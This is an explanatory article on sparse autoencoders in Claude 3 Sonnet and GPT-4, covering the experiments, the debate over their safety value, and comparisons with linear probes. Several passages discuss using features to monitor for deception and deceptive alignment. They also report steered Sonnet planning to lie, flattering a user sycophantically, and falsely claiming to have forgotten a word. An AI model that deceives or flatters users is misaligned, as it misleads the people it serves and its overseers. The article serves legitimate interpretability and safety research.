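# Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" and the debate over sparse autoencoders' value for AI safety

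## How sparse autoencoders work and what safety researchers hoped for, up to early 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network into components. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set, and people can often describe what a component responds to. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal parts. It became widely known in May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of such components in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. OpenAI reported the same for GPT-4 a month later. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this makes AI any safer, and much of the disagreement goes back to hopes they formed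 when the method had worked only on very small models.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers from bottom to top. Each layer uses this vector to compute a result, then adds the result to the vector. Most layers also contain a block of neurons, units that each output a single number.

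Researchers can record every neuron and can silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic explained in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. But a single neuron rarely represents a single thing. In one small language model, the same neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The axes of the residual stream are even harder to interpret because they are essentially arbitrary. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would change the axes without changing the model's behaviour.

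The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more at nearly right angles. Because these directions overlap, the presence of one concept registers faintly along the directions of others, an effect called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important concepts when all five were usually present. When the concepts were rare, it stored more than two in overlapping directions, because rare concepts seldom occur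 together and interfere. The researchers considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

One way out would be to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that Anthropic had tried this, even training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Training tends to produce such neurons because they can give better predictions. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that one right and splits its probability evenly among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always splits its probability between two answers, for a lower loss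 of ln 2, about 0.7.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for the directions after the model has been trained, without changing the model. This task is called dictionary learning, and it involves finding a set of directions such that each of many given vectors is approximately a sum of a few of them. Because there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sums would fit any one vector, and the problem is solvable only because each sum must use few directions. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover information that the model itself cannot access.

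The SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a number for each feature *i* from the activation vector *x*:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature therefore stays at zero unless *x* points far enough along $w_i$. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features:

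$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and *b* is an offset that is the same for every input. A "feature" is a unit together with its direction. A "concept" is the human idea that a feature appears to track, such as Arabic script. Whether the feature really matches the concept needs to be tested.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

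$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers choose. A feature that improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty ends up at zero, which makes the activations sparse. The loss does not measure meaning or use human labels or the model's output. In Templeton and colleagues' version, directions may have any length, and the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty by making activations small and directions long.

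The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. A heavier penalty lowers L0 and makes the reconstruction worse, as figures from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) show for SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| Penalty weight λ | L0 | Normalised reconstruction error | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
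| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The last column concerns the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because the comparison is usually with setting the activations to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out that zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well against it.

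Some features never activate. In the 2024 papers, a feature is dead if it stays at zero over ten million tokens. Dead features use up computation and contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

### A worked example, and shrinkage

Suppose a model's activation is *x* = (3, 4), ignoring the offsets. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), an SAE can rebuild *x* exactly from feature activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, it needs only one feature activation of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the penalty is 5. The error is zero either way, so the single direction gives the lower loss. If activations like *x* are common in the data, training will tend to turn a feature's direction towards theirs.

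The same arithmetic can produce features that don't match the model's own. Suppose (1, 0) stood for the word "the" and (0, 1) for physics text, and the model represented the two separately. The penalty would still favour a single feature for "the" in physics text. SAEs produce many such features, including more than a hundred for "the" in one of Anthropic's dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity, but they thought the model probably does store some of these combinations, because they allow more precise predictions.

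When the activation is free to vary, the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate it. With λ = 1 and one active feature of strength *f*, the loss is (5 − *f*)² + *f*. The loss is 5 at *f* = 5 and reaches its minimum of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75 at *f* = 4.5, so the SAE returns (2.7, 3.6) instead of the true (3, 4). For other penalty weights below 10, the best value is 5 − λ/2, so the shortfall grows with the penalty.

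Researchers call this shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues trace it to a 1996 result by the statistician Robert Tibshirani on L1 penalties in general. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures it with a ratio that equals 1 when there is no shrinkage and would be 0.9 in the example above. Standard SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as λ rose. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept the same features active and re-optimised only their strengths. The activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap. The same kind of test by Gao and colleagues closed only part of the gap to an SAE without an L1 penalty, so shrinkage is probably not the only weakness of the standard design.

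### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. A researcher collects labelled examples, say true and false statements, and fits the direction that best separates the two sets. Probes are easy to train, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and have labels for it. Probes can also mislead researchers about a network's parts. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model with a detector for dog heads. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well, so a probe on that layer will find a "dog detector" even though the layer may have no such unit.

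Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. Researchers can add a direction to the residual stream or clamp a feature, fixing its value regardless of the input. The direction need not come from an SAE. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a separate line of work, representation engineering, that aims to strengthen concepts such as honesty and harmlessness in a model.

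### Anthropic's one-layer experiment

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023, made the most detailed case for SAEs up to that point. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and closely examined one dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 of which were dead.

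Many of the rest were very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and no single neuron did anything similar. When the researchers fixed features at high values, the model's text changed to match their interpretations of those features. To see how typical the good examples were, one researcher scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features, on a scale where the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small and the rater was on the team, but an automated test also favored features. Anthropic's Claude used written explanations of features and neurons to predict which tokens each makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where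 guessing would give 50%.

The 4,096 features recovered only 79% of what the neurons contributed to the model's predictions, though the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also divided the features more finely, an effect known as feature splitting. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues suspected that there might be no correct number of features.

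Meanwhile, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for the residual streams of two multi-layer models, the larger with about 410 million parameters. The features were easier to explain than neurons or the output of standard statistical decompositions, but this advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

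Researchers did not know whether any of this would work on a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features for every neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Many of its features would be so rare that training it might require a substantial fraction of the model's own training text, and the SAE could cost more than the model. Researchers also did not know how the necessary number of features or amount of data would grow with model size, and they had no agreed measure of a good feature. By April 2024 Anthropic had trained SAEs with a few million features without trouble, but still listed shrinkage among the problems to fix.

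### The safety hopes

The most ambitious hope, enumerative safety, was to check a model by listing all its features and showing that none is dangerous. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on familiar data, but Olah wanted to be able to say that "a model will never lie", even in situations that no test had covered. A complete list of features might support such a claim because it would cover, in a sense, everything the model can do. Elhage and colleagues, who set out the idea in 2022, noted that a model that understands the world will have features for deception anyway, so the useful claim would be that certain computations don't use them. Supporting that claim would require both a complete list of features and an account of how they interact, and even the one-layer model did not yield a complete list. Olah called the idea "highly speculative" and gave it a significant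 chance of failing.

Detecting deception is a much less demanding goal. If one or a few features were reliably active whenever a model was deceiving its user, developers could monitor them while the model ran and ignore the rest of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues listed this sort of monitoring among the uses of a good decomposition. The features would have to respond to the model's own deception and stay inactive when the model was only reading a story about a liar. Anyone with labelled examples of deception can also train a linear probe for the same purpose, so an SAE has to work better or require fewer resources to be worth using.

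SAEs are far better than probes at finding problems that nobody thought to look for, which Elhage and colleagues called "unknown unknowns". An SAE trains without labels, so it can find a concept that no researcher had in mind. The base64 features are a harmless example. Two of the three had obvious roles, one for letters and one for digits, while the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. They had not expected the model to draw that distinction. Such a search can be useful even if it is incomplete, but a person or another AI system has to go through the features and recognise a worrying one.

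Finally, researchers hoped to remove unwanted behaviour by turning off the features behind it, and there was already some evidence for this from small models. Anthropic found that doubling or deleting single features in a four-layer model affected its predictions more than chance would suggest, and drew attention to work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had edited features in a 70-million-parameter model to reduce bias. Such edits also need to be precise, because one that removes an unwanted behaviour but damages everything else is of little use. Cunningham and colleagues tested precision on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They changed the name by copying feature values from a version of the sentence with a different recipient. This took fewer and smaller edits than the same operation with principal components,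 a standard statistical decomposition. However, the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the model's answer as close to the target, because their reconstructions left out more of the activation.

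## May and June 2024: features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues published their results on 21 May 2024. They had trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the neuron layers, so working with it took less compute, and the researchers expected to find abstract concepts in the middle of the model. The SAEs' training text resembled Sonnet's, but it included no images and none of the chat-formatted conversations Anthropic had used for fine-tuning.

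Each SAE had fewer than 300 features active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. Many features in the two larger SAEs were dead. Going from 4 million features to 34 million, an eightfold increase, therefore gave only about four times as many working features:

| SAE | Features | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
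| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The computation needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The team ran many trials to learn how best to divide a given amount of computation between the two, and found that the loss fell approximately as a power law in computation, so each doubling cut it by about the same proportion. They had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, but in their experience dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, so they relied on the loss.

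### Evidence that the features are interpretable

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept was present whenever its feature was active. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, compare descriptions of features with the text that activated them, and score each match from 0, if the feature was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the highlighted words. The team scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, described as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations nearly always fitted the description, while weak ones were less specific. The bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four because their meanings were plain, but randomly chosen features also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons.

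They found it harder to determine whether a feature is active every time its concept appears. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature was the most active on average in every language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE's training data contained no images.

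The most thorough case study concerned a feature for errors in code. It was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it detected more than typos. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, Sonnet produced a made-up error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These interventions showed that the feature affected Sonnet's output, which could not be inferred just from its being active on errors.

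An SAE would add little if its features only copied individual neurons, so "Scaling Monosemanticity" compared a random sample of features from the 1M SAE with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In a separate test, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much more accurate for the features.

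Features could also reveal intermediate steps in a computation. Sonnet can complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires linking Bryant to California and California to Sacramento. The researchers turned off the active features one at a time. The five with the largest effect on the answer represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so anyone looking only at the most active features would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the influential features mostly reflected the input or the output.

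### What the dictionaries missed

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. To look for a concept's feature, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then described those features, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

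Anthropic's researchers used the same approach on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M SAE, that means about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

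If an SAE has to be trained on a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data would grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then take 83 times as much data and nearly 7,000 times as much computation. Feature splitting would also use up some of the extra features, as when a single San Francisco feature in the 1M SAE became two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE.

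A missing feature does not always mean missing information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computation than training Sonnet had. Enumerative safety needs a complete list of features, so these methods could not achieve it.

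### Features related to safety

The dictionaries included features for security vulnerabilities, bias, flattery, secrecy, power-seeking and biological weapons. One feature matched the "treacherous turn", the AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The texts that activated it most were about people and companies, including a complaint about prosecutors who break their word and another about online platforms that introduce ads once they dominate a market. Clamping some of these features changed Sonnet's behaviour in matching ways. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote out a plan to lie to the user. With a feature for sycophantic praise turned up, it called a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius.

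The researchers were not surprised to find such features in a model trained on so much human writing. They were more interested in when the features become active, and they cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested deception detection with a single prompt, which asked Sonnet to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The example supports the hope that SAEs can find "unknown unknowns", since few people would have thought to train a probe for inner conflict. It is much weaker evidence that SAEs can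 detect lies, because a feature for dilemmas is presumably active in plenty of honest conversations too, and one prompt can't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

Templeton and colleagues also compared features with directions found without an SAE. They took seven features that had worked for steering and that one or two examples had been enough to locate. For each, they used the same examples to compute a probe direction, subtracting the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, steering with the probe direction worked about as well as steering with the feature. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature worked. The researchers could not interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them most.

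This comparison favoured the features, because it covered only cases where a feature had already succeeded and gave the probes only a handful of examples. The researchers acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more data, and they thought the main value of features was in uncovering concepts that nobody had specified in advance. They stated that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful.

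### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In the original experiments, Anthropic's researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model told them it was the bridge.

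The demo made the causal claim easy to see. Anthropic had not told the model to play a part or trained it on new examples, so the altered feature must have produced the change. Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity, but the effect on its answers was imprecise. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, recorded a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that called for baked bricks and a gallon of seawater and then told the cook to cross the bridge by hot air balloon. An on-screen notice warned users not to expect reasonable responses.

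Such side effects may be hard to avoid. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get an interesting result, and the model tended to produce nonsense when they set the feature to around a hundred times its maximum. The demo also included no comparison with a simpler steering method and no test of whether steering could make a model safer without making it less useful. Anthropic later examined that trade-off with 29 features related to social bias and described the results as mixed.

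### OpenAI's TopK autoencoder

OpenAI published its own large-scale results on 6 June 2024. Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a rule, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013, that keeps only the *k* largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

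Here *z* is the list of feature activations, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ hold the encoder weights and the feature directions, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The main loss is only the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. The rule enforces sparsity, so researchers can set L0 directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach it.

This removes shrinkage because the loss no longer penalises large activations. In the earlier example, the loss becomes (5 − *f*)², and its minimum moves from *f* = 4.5 to the true value of 5. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the strengths of the active features in TopK SAEs, the strengths did not generally rise. The rule gives every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the token is, which the researchers thought was probably not ideal.

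Dead features were a serious problem here too, and up to 90% of features died in OpenAI's tests without countermeasures. A feature that never makes the top *k* gets no signal from the main loss, so it has little chance of recovering. Gao and colleagues started each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially responded to activations it could help reconstruct. They also added a second loss that uses dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. This loss typically involved the 512 most active dead features, had a weight of 1/32, and increased the computation needed for training by only about 10%.

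With these changes, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. That is more than in Anthropic's SAE with 34 million total features, although live features in two different models are not directly comparable.

### The scaling law

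Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error of a fully trained SAE depends on the number of features *n* and the number active per token *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

For GPT-4 the fitted values were α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. *L* is the normalised error, so a value of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. At *k* = 32, where ln *k* is about 3.47, the formula reduces to

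$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

With 2¹⁷ features, about 131,000, the first term is 0.220 and the total is 0.419. With 2²⁴ features, about 16.8 million, the first term is 0.100 and the total is 0.299. Making the dictionary 128 times larger cuts the first term by a little over half. Halving it again would take about 70 times as many features, or 1.2 billion. The remaining 0.199 of the error does not shrink as the dictionary grows.

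OpenAI lacked the compute to train the 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving, so the figure of 0.299 is predicted from the formula, not measured. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that the fit also comes from one layer.

The constant term surprised Gao and colleagues at first, because a big enough dictionary could in principle give every activation its own direction and rebuild it perfectly. They suspected that some of the activity has little or no structure for an SAE to learn. When they trained SAEs on random noise, the error fell very slowly as they added features, with an exponent of −0.04 compared with about −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. Error that falls this slowly would look constant over the range they tested.

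A falling reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE is finding new concepts. Some concepts may occupy a continuous curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that an SAE can sometimes lower its loss most by covering a common manifold with more and more features instead of learning rarer concepts. Gao and colleagues did not rely on reconstruction error alone, because an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could have no error and still reveal nothing about the model.

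### Four measures of quality

They therefore tested their SAEs in four other ways, mostly on GPT-2 small:

- **Downstream loss** is the harm to the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.
- **Probe loss** measures whether the SAE has features for concepts that researchers expect to find. The team assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer.
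- **Explainability** measures whether a simple pattern of tokens can predict when a feature is active. The pattern has to cover the feature's activations without covering much else. "Stop" would be a poor explanation for a feature that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".
- **Ablation sparsity** measures how widely the model's predictions change when researchers turn off one feature. The effects were equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible token predictions, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

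Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. The best value of *k*, the number of active features, was less clear, because raising it improved the probe and ablation results but made the features harder to explain. When *k* came close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, many features were active much of the time and the gains reversed.

By the usual comparison with zeroed activations, the GPT-4 SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its computation. Both figures can be true because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. Suppose, hypothetically, that the intact model has a loss of 2 and the zeroed model a loss of 12. Recovering 98.2% of that gap leaves a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small next to 10, but language models improve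 slowly as developers add computation, so it could cancel the benefit of training with ten times as much. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training computation. It is also more informative for safety, because it indicates that anyone who studied GPT-4 only through these features would miss much of what separates it from a considerably weaker model.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the research, acknowledged that many features had no clear pattern or were sometimes active on unrelated text, and that the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was correct. OpenAI hoped to test features for monitoring and steering its models in the near term, but expected that a full map of a leading model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features.

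## May 2024 to March 2025: the first criticisms and Google DeepMind's decision

Criticism of "Scaling Monosemanticity" began on the day it came out. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper on 5 May 2024, each with a probability. On 21 May he checked them against the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024):

| Prediction | Probability | Met? |
|---|---|---|
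| People judge by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Steering with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No |
| A model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while the SAE is in place | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
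| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training on feature activations | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model | 5% | No |

Each prediction that came true added one minus its probability to the score, and each that failed subtracted its probability. The total is therefore the number of predictions that came true minus the number Casper expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74, which is mildly disappointing. The seven low probabilities add up to 1, so Casper expected about one of those results, but none occurred. If the seven were independent, the chance of this was one in three under his probabilities.

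### The objections

Casper thought the experiments were brilliant, but he objected that they relied on examples the researchers had chosen and did not show that SAEs were better than the tools engineers already had. In the comments, he described a fairer test of steering. Researchers would take a list of edits drawn up by someone else, make them with an SAE, and compare the results with fine-tuning and other editing methods. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward because an SAE takes a lot of computation before anyone can use it.

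Casper also asked whether Anthropic's interpretability work was turning into "safety washing", meaning research that does more for a company's reputation than for safety. As part of his evidence, he cited how others had used such research, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told the UK's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem in AI. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind was also working on SAEs, blamed the firm, not Anthropic. Another commenter pointed out that Olah and the paper had been clear about how much work remained. Casper accepted this as basically fair, but still wanted researchers to guard against misreadings. The episode is weak evidence about anyone's motives at Anthropic, since the false claim came from another firm with its own interests.

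Other critics doubted that the features could be used for monitoring. Aaron Scher looked at a feature for dangerous AI systems and found text plainly about AI risk among its weakest activations, which a monitor that ignored weak activations would miss. Robert Aizi's *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) raised nearly the opposite concern. Judging by eye from a graph, Aizi estimated that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clearly related to the bridge in less than 10% of its activations. If both problems affect the same feature, raising the cut-off to reduce false alarms would make a monitor miss more real cases. However, the two critics examined different features, and neither measured error rates. Scher also noted the lack of benchmarks. Anthropic could have checked, for example, whether clamping the sycophancy features changed Sonnet's results on existing sycophancy tests.

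Another commenter on *EIS XIII* questioned enumerative safety, arguing that it would probably need far more advanced and precise methods to test for deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The commenter expected a test without such methods to provide no more than "a bit or two of evidence". One bit doubles the odds of a claim, so two bits would raise someone's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 80%, far short of the assurance Olah had wanted.

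### The replies

Defenders replied that scaling was worth testing in itself. Before the paper, one could have argued that the method would work either better or worse on large models. Outside researchers could run some of the missing comparisons, but they could not train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024). Casper was asking whether SAEs outcompete the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether they work and what they can do. Mowshowitz thought Casper's standard was unreasonable for a single paper but a useful corrective for overexcited people. He expected most of the missing results within a year. As evidence against cherry-picking, he cited the 3,000 randomly chosen features that Anthropic had published. Readers can use these to judge whether typical features are interpretable,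 but not to answer Casper's question about usefulness. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's long list of limitations did not include practical usefulness.

Olah hoped that developers could monitor or steer features in deployed models, use them as a "test set" for alignment methods, and perhaps build an "affirmative safety case", a positive argument that a model is safe. Mowshowitz warned that features might stop reflecting a model's behaviour just when developers need them to, if developers begin to train models on the results of such tests. Sonnet's training had not depended on how its features looked to an observer.

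Nanda thought the two sides were partly arguing about different things. In his view, the researchers wanted to show that SAEs scale and find abstract features, while many critics were responding to the excitement, much of which came from people who had never seen steering before. John Pressman, another commentator, argued that control was the wrong measure, because someone who trains a steering vector imposes their own categories on the model, whereas an SAE can reveal something about the categories the model uses.

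### Comparisons with simpler methods

Over the next ten months, researchers ran many of the comparisons Casper had wanted. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalled learning little in the first half of the year, when the team was trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" without knowing whether the technique was useful. In March 2025, a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented the team's own test and reviewed the others.

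Most of the results went against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built from SAE features with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets, and the SAE probes rarely did better. They had an advantage when many training labels were wrong, on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature, and possibly when there were few examples. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which safety researchers had hoped would be one of the main uses of SAEs.

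On AxBench, a benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, prompting was the best way to steer a model, and SAEs were not competitive. Farrell and colleagues tried to make models forget hazardous biology by suppressing the relevant features. This removed some knowledge, but with side effects at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more favourable result, finding that SAE features were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They trained the classifier on each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which made it more sensitive to evidence scattered through the text. The advantage may come more from this pooling than from the features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooled SAE probes did not consistently beat probes with an attention head, which learns how much weight to give each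 token.

Smith and colleagues knew of a few other successes but considered most niche. In one, Karvonen and colleagues worked with concepts such as whether text is a regular expression, a search pattern used in programming. Such a concept is probably easy for an SAE to represent with its own feature.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

The DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

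They expected ordinary linear probes to perform better on data similar to the training examples, but thought SAE probes might perform better on out-of-distribution data. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of the residual stream, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features might use only the important concepts, such as danger and violence.

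For training, the team combined harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included harmless prompts that sound toxic. The team also added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training, to some harmful prompts. It turned other harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for instance by asking only how many words they contained. The out-of-distribution set used jailbreaks and innocent rewordings absent from training. The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

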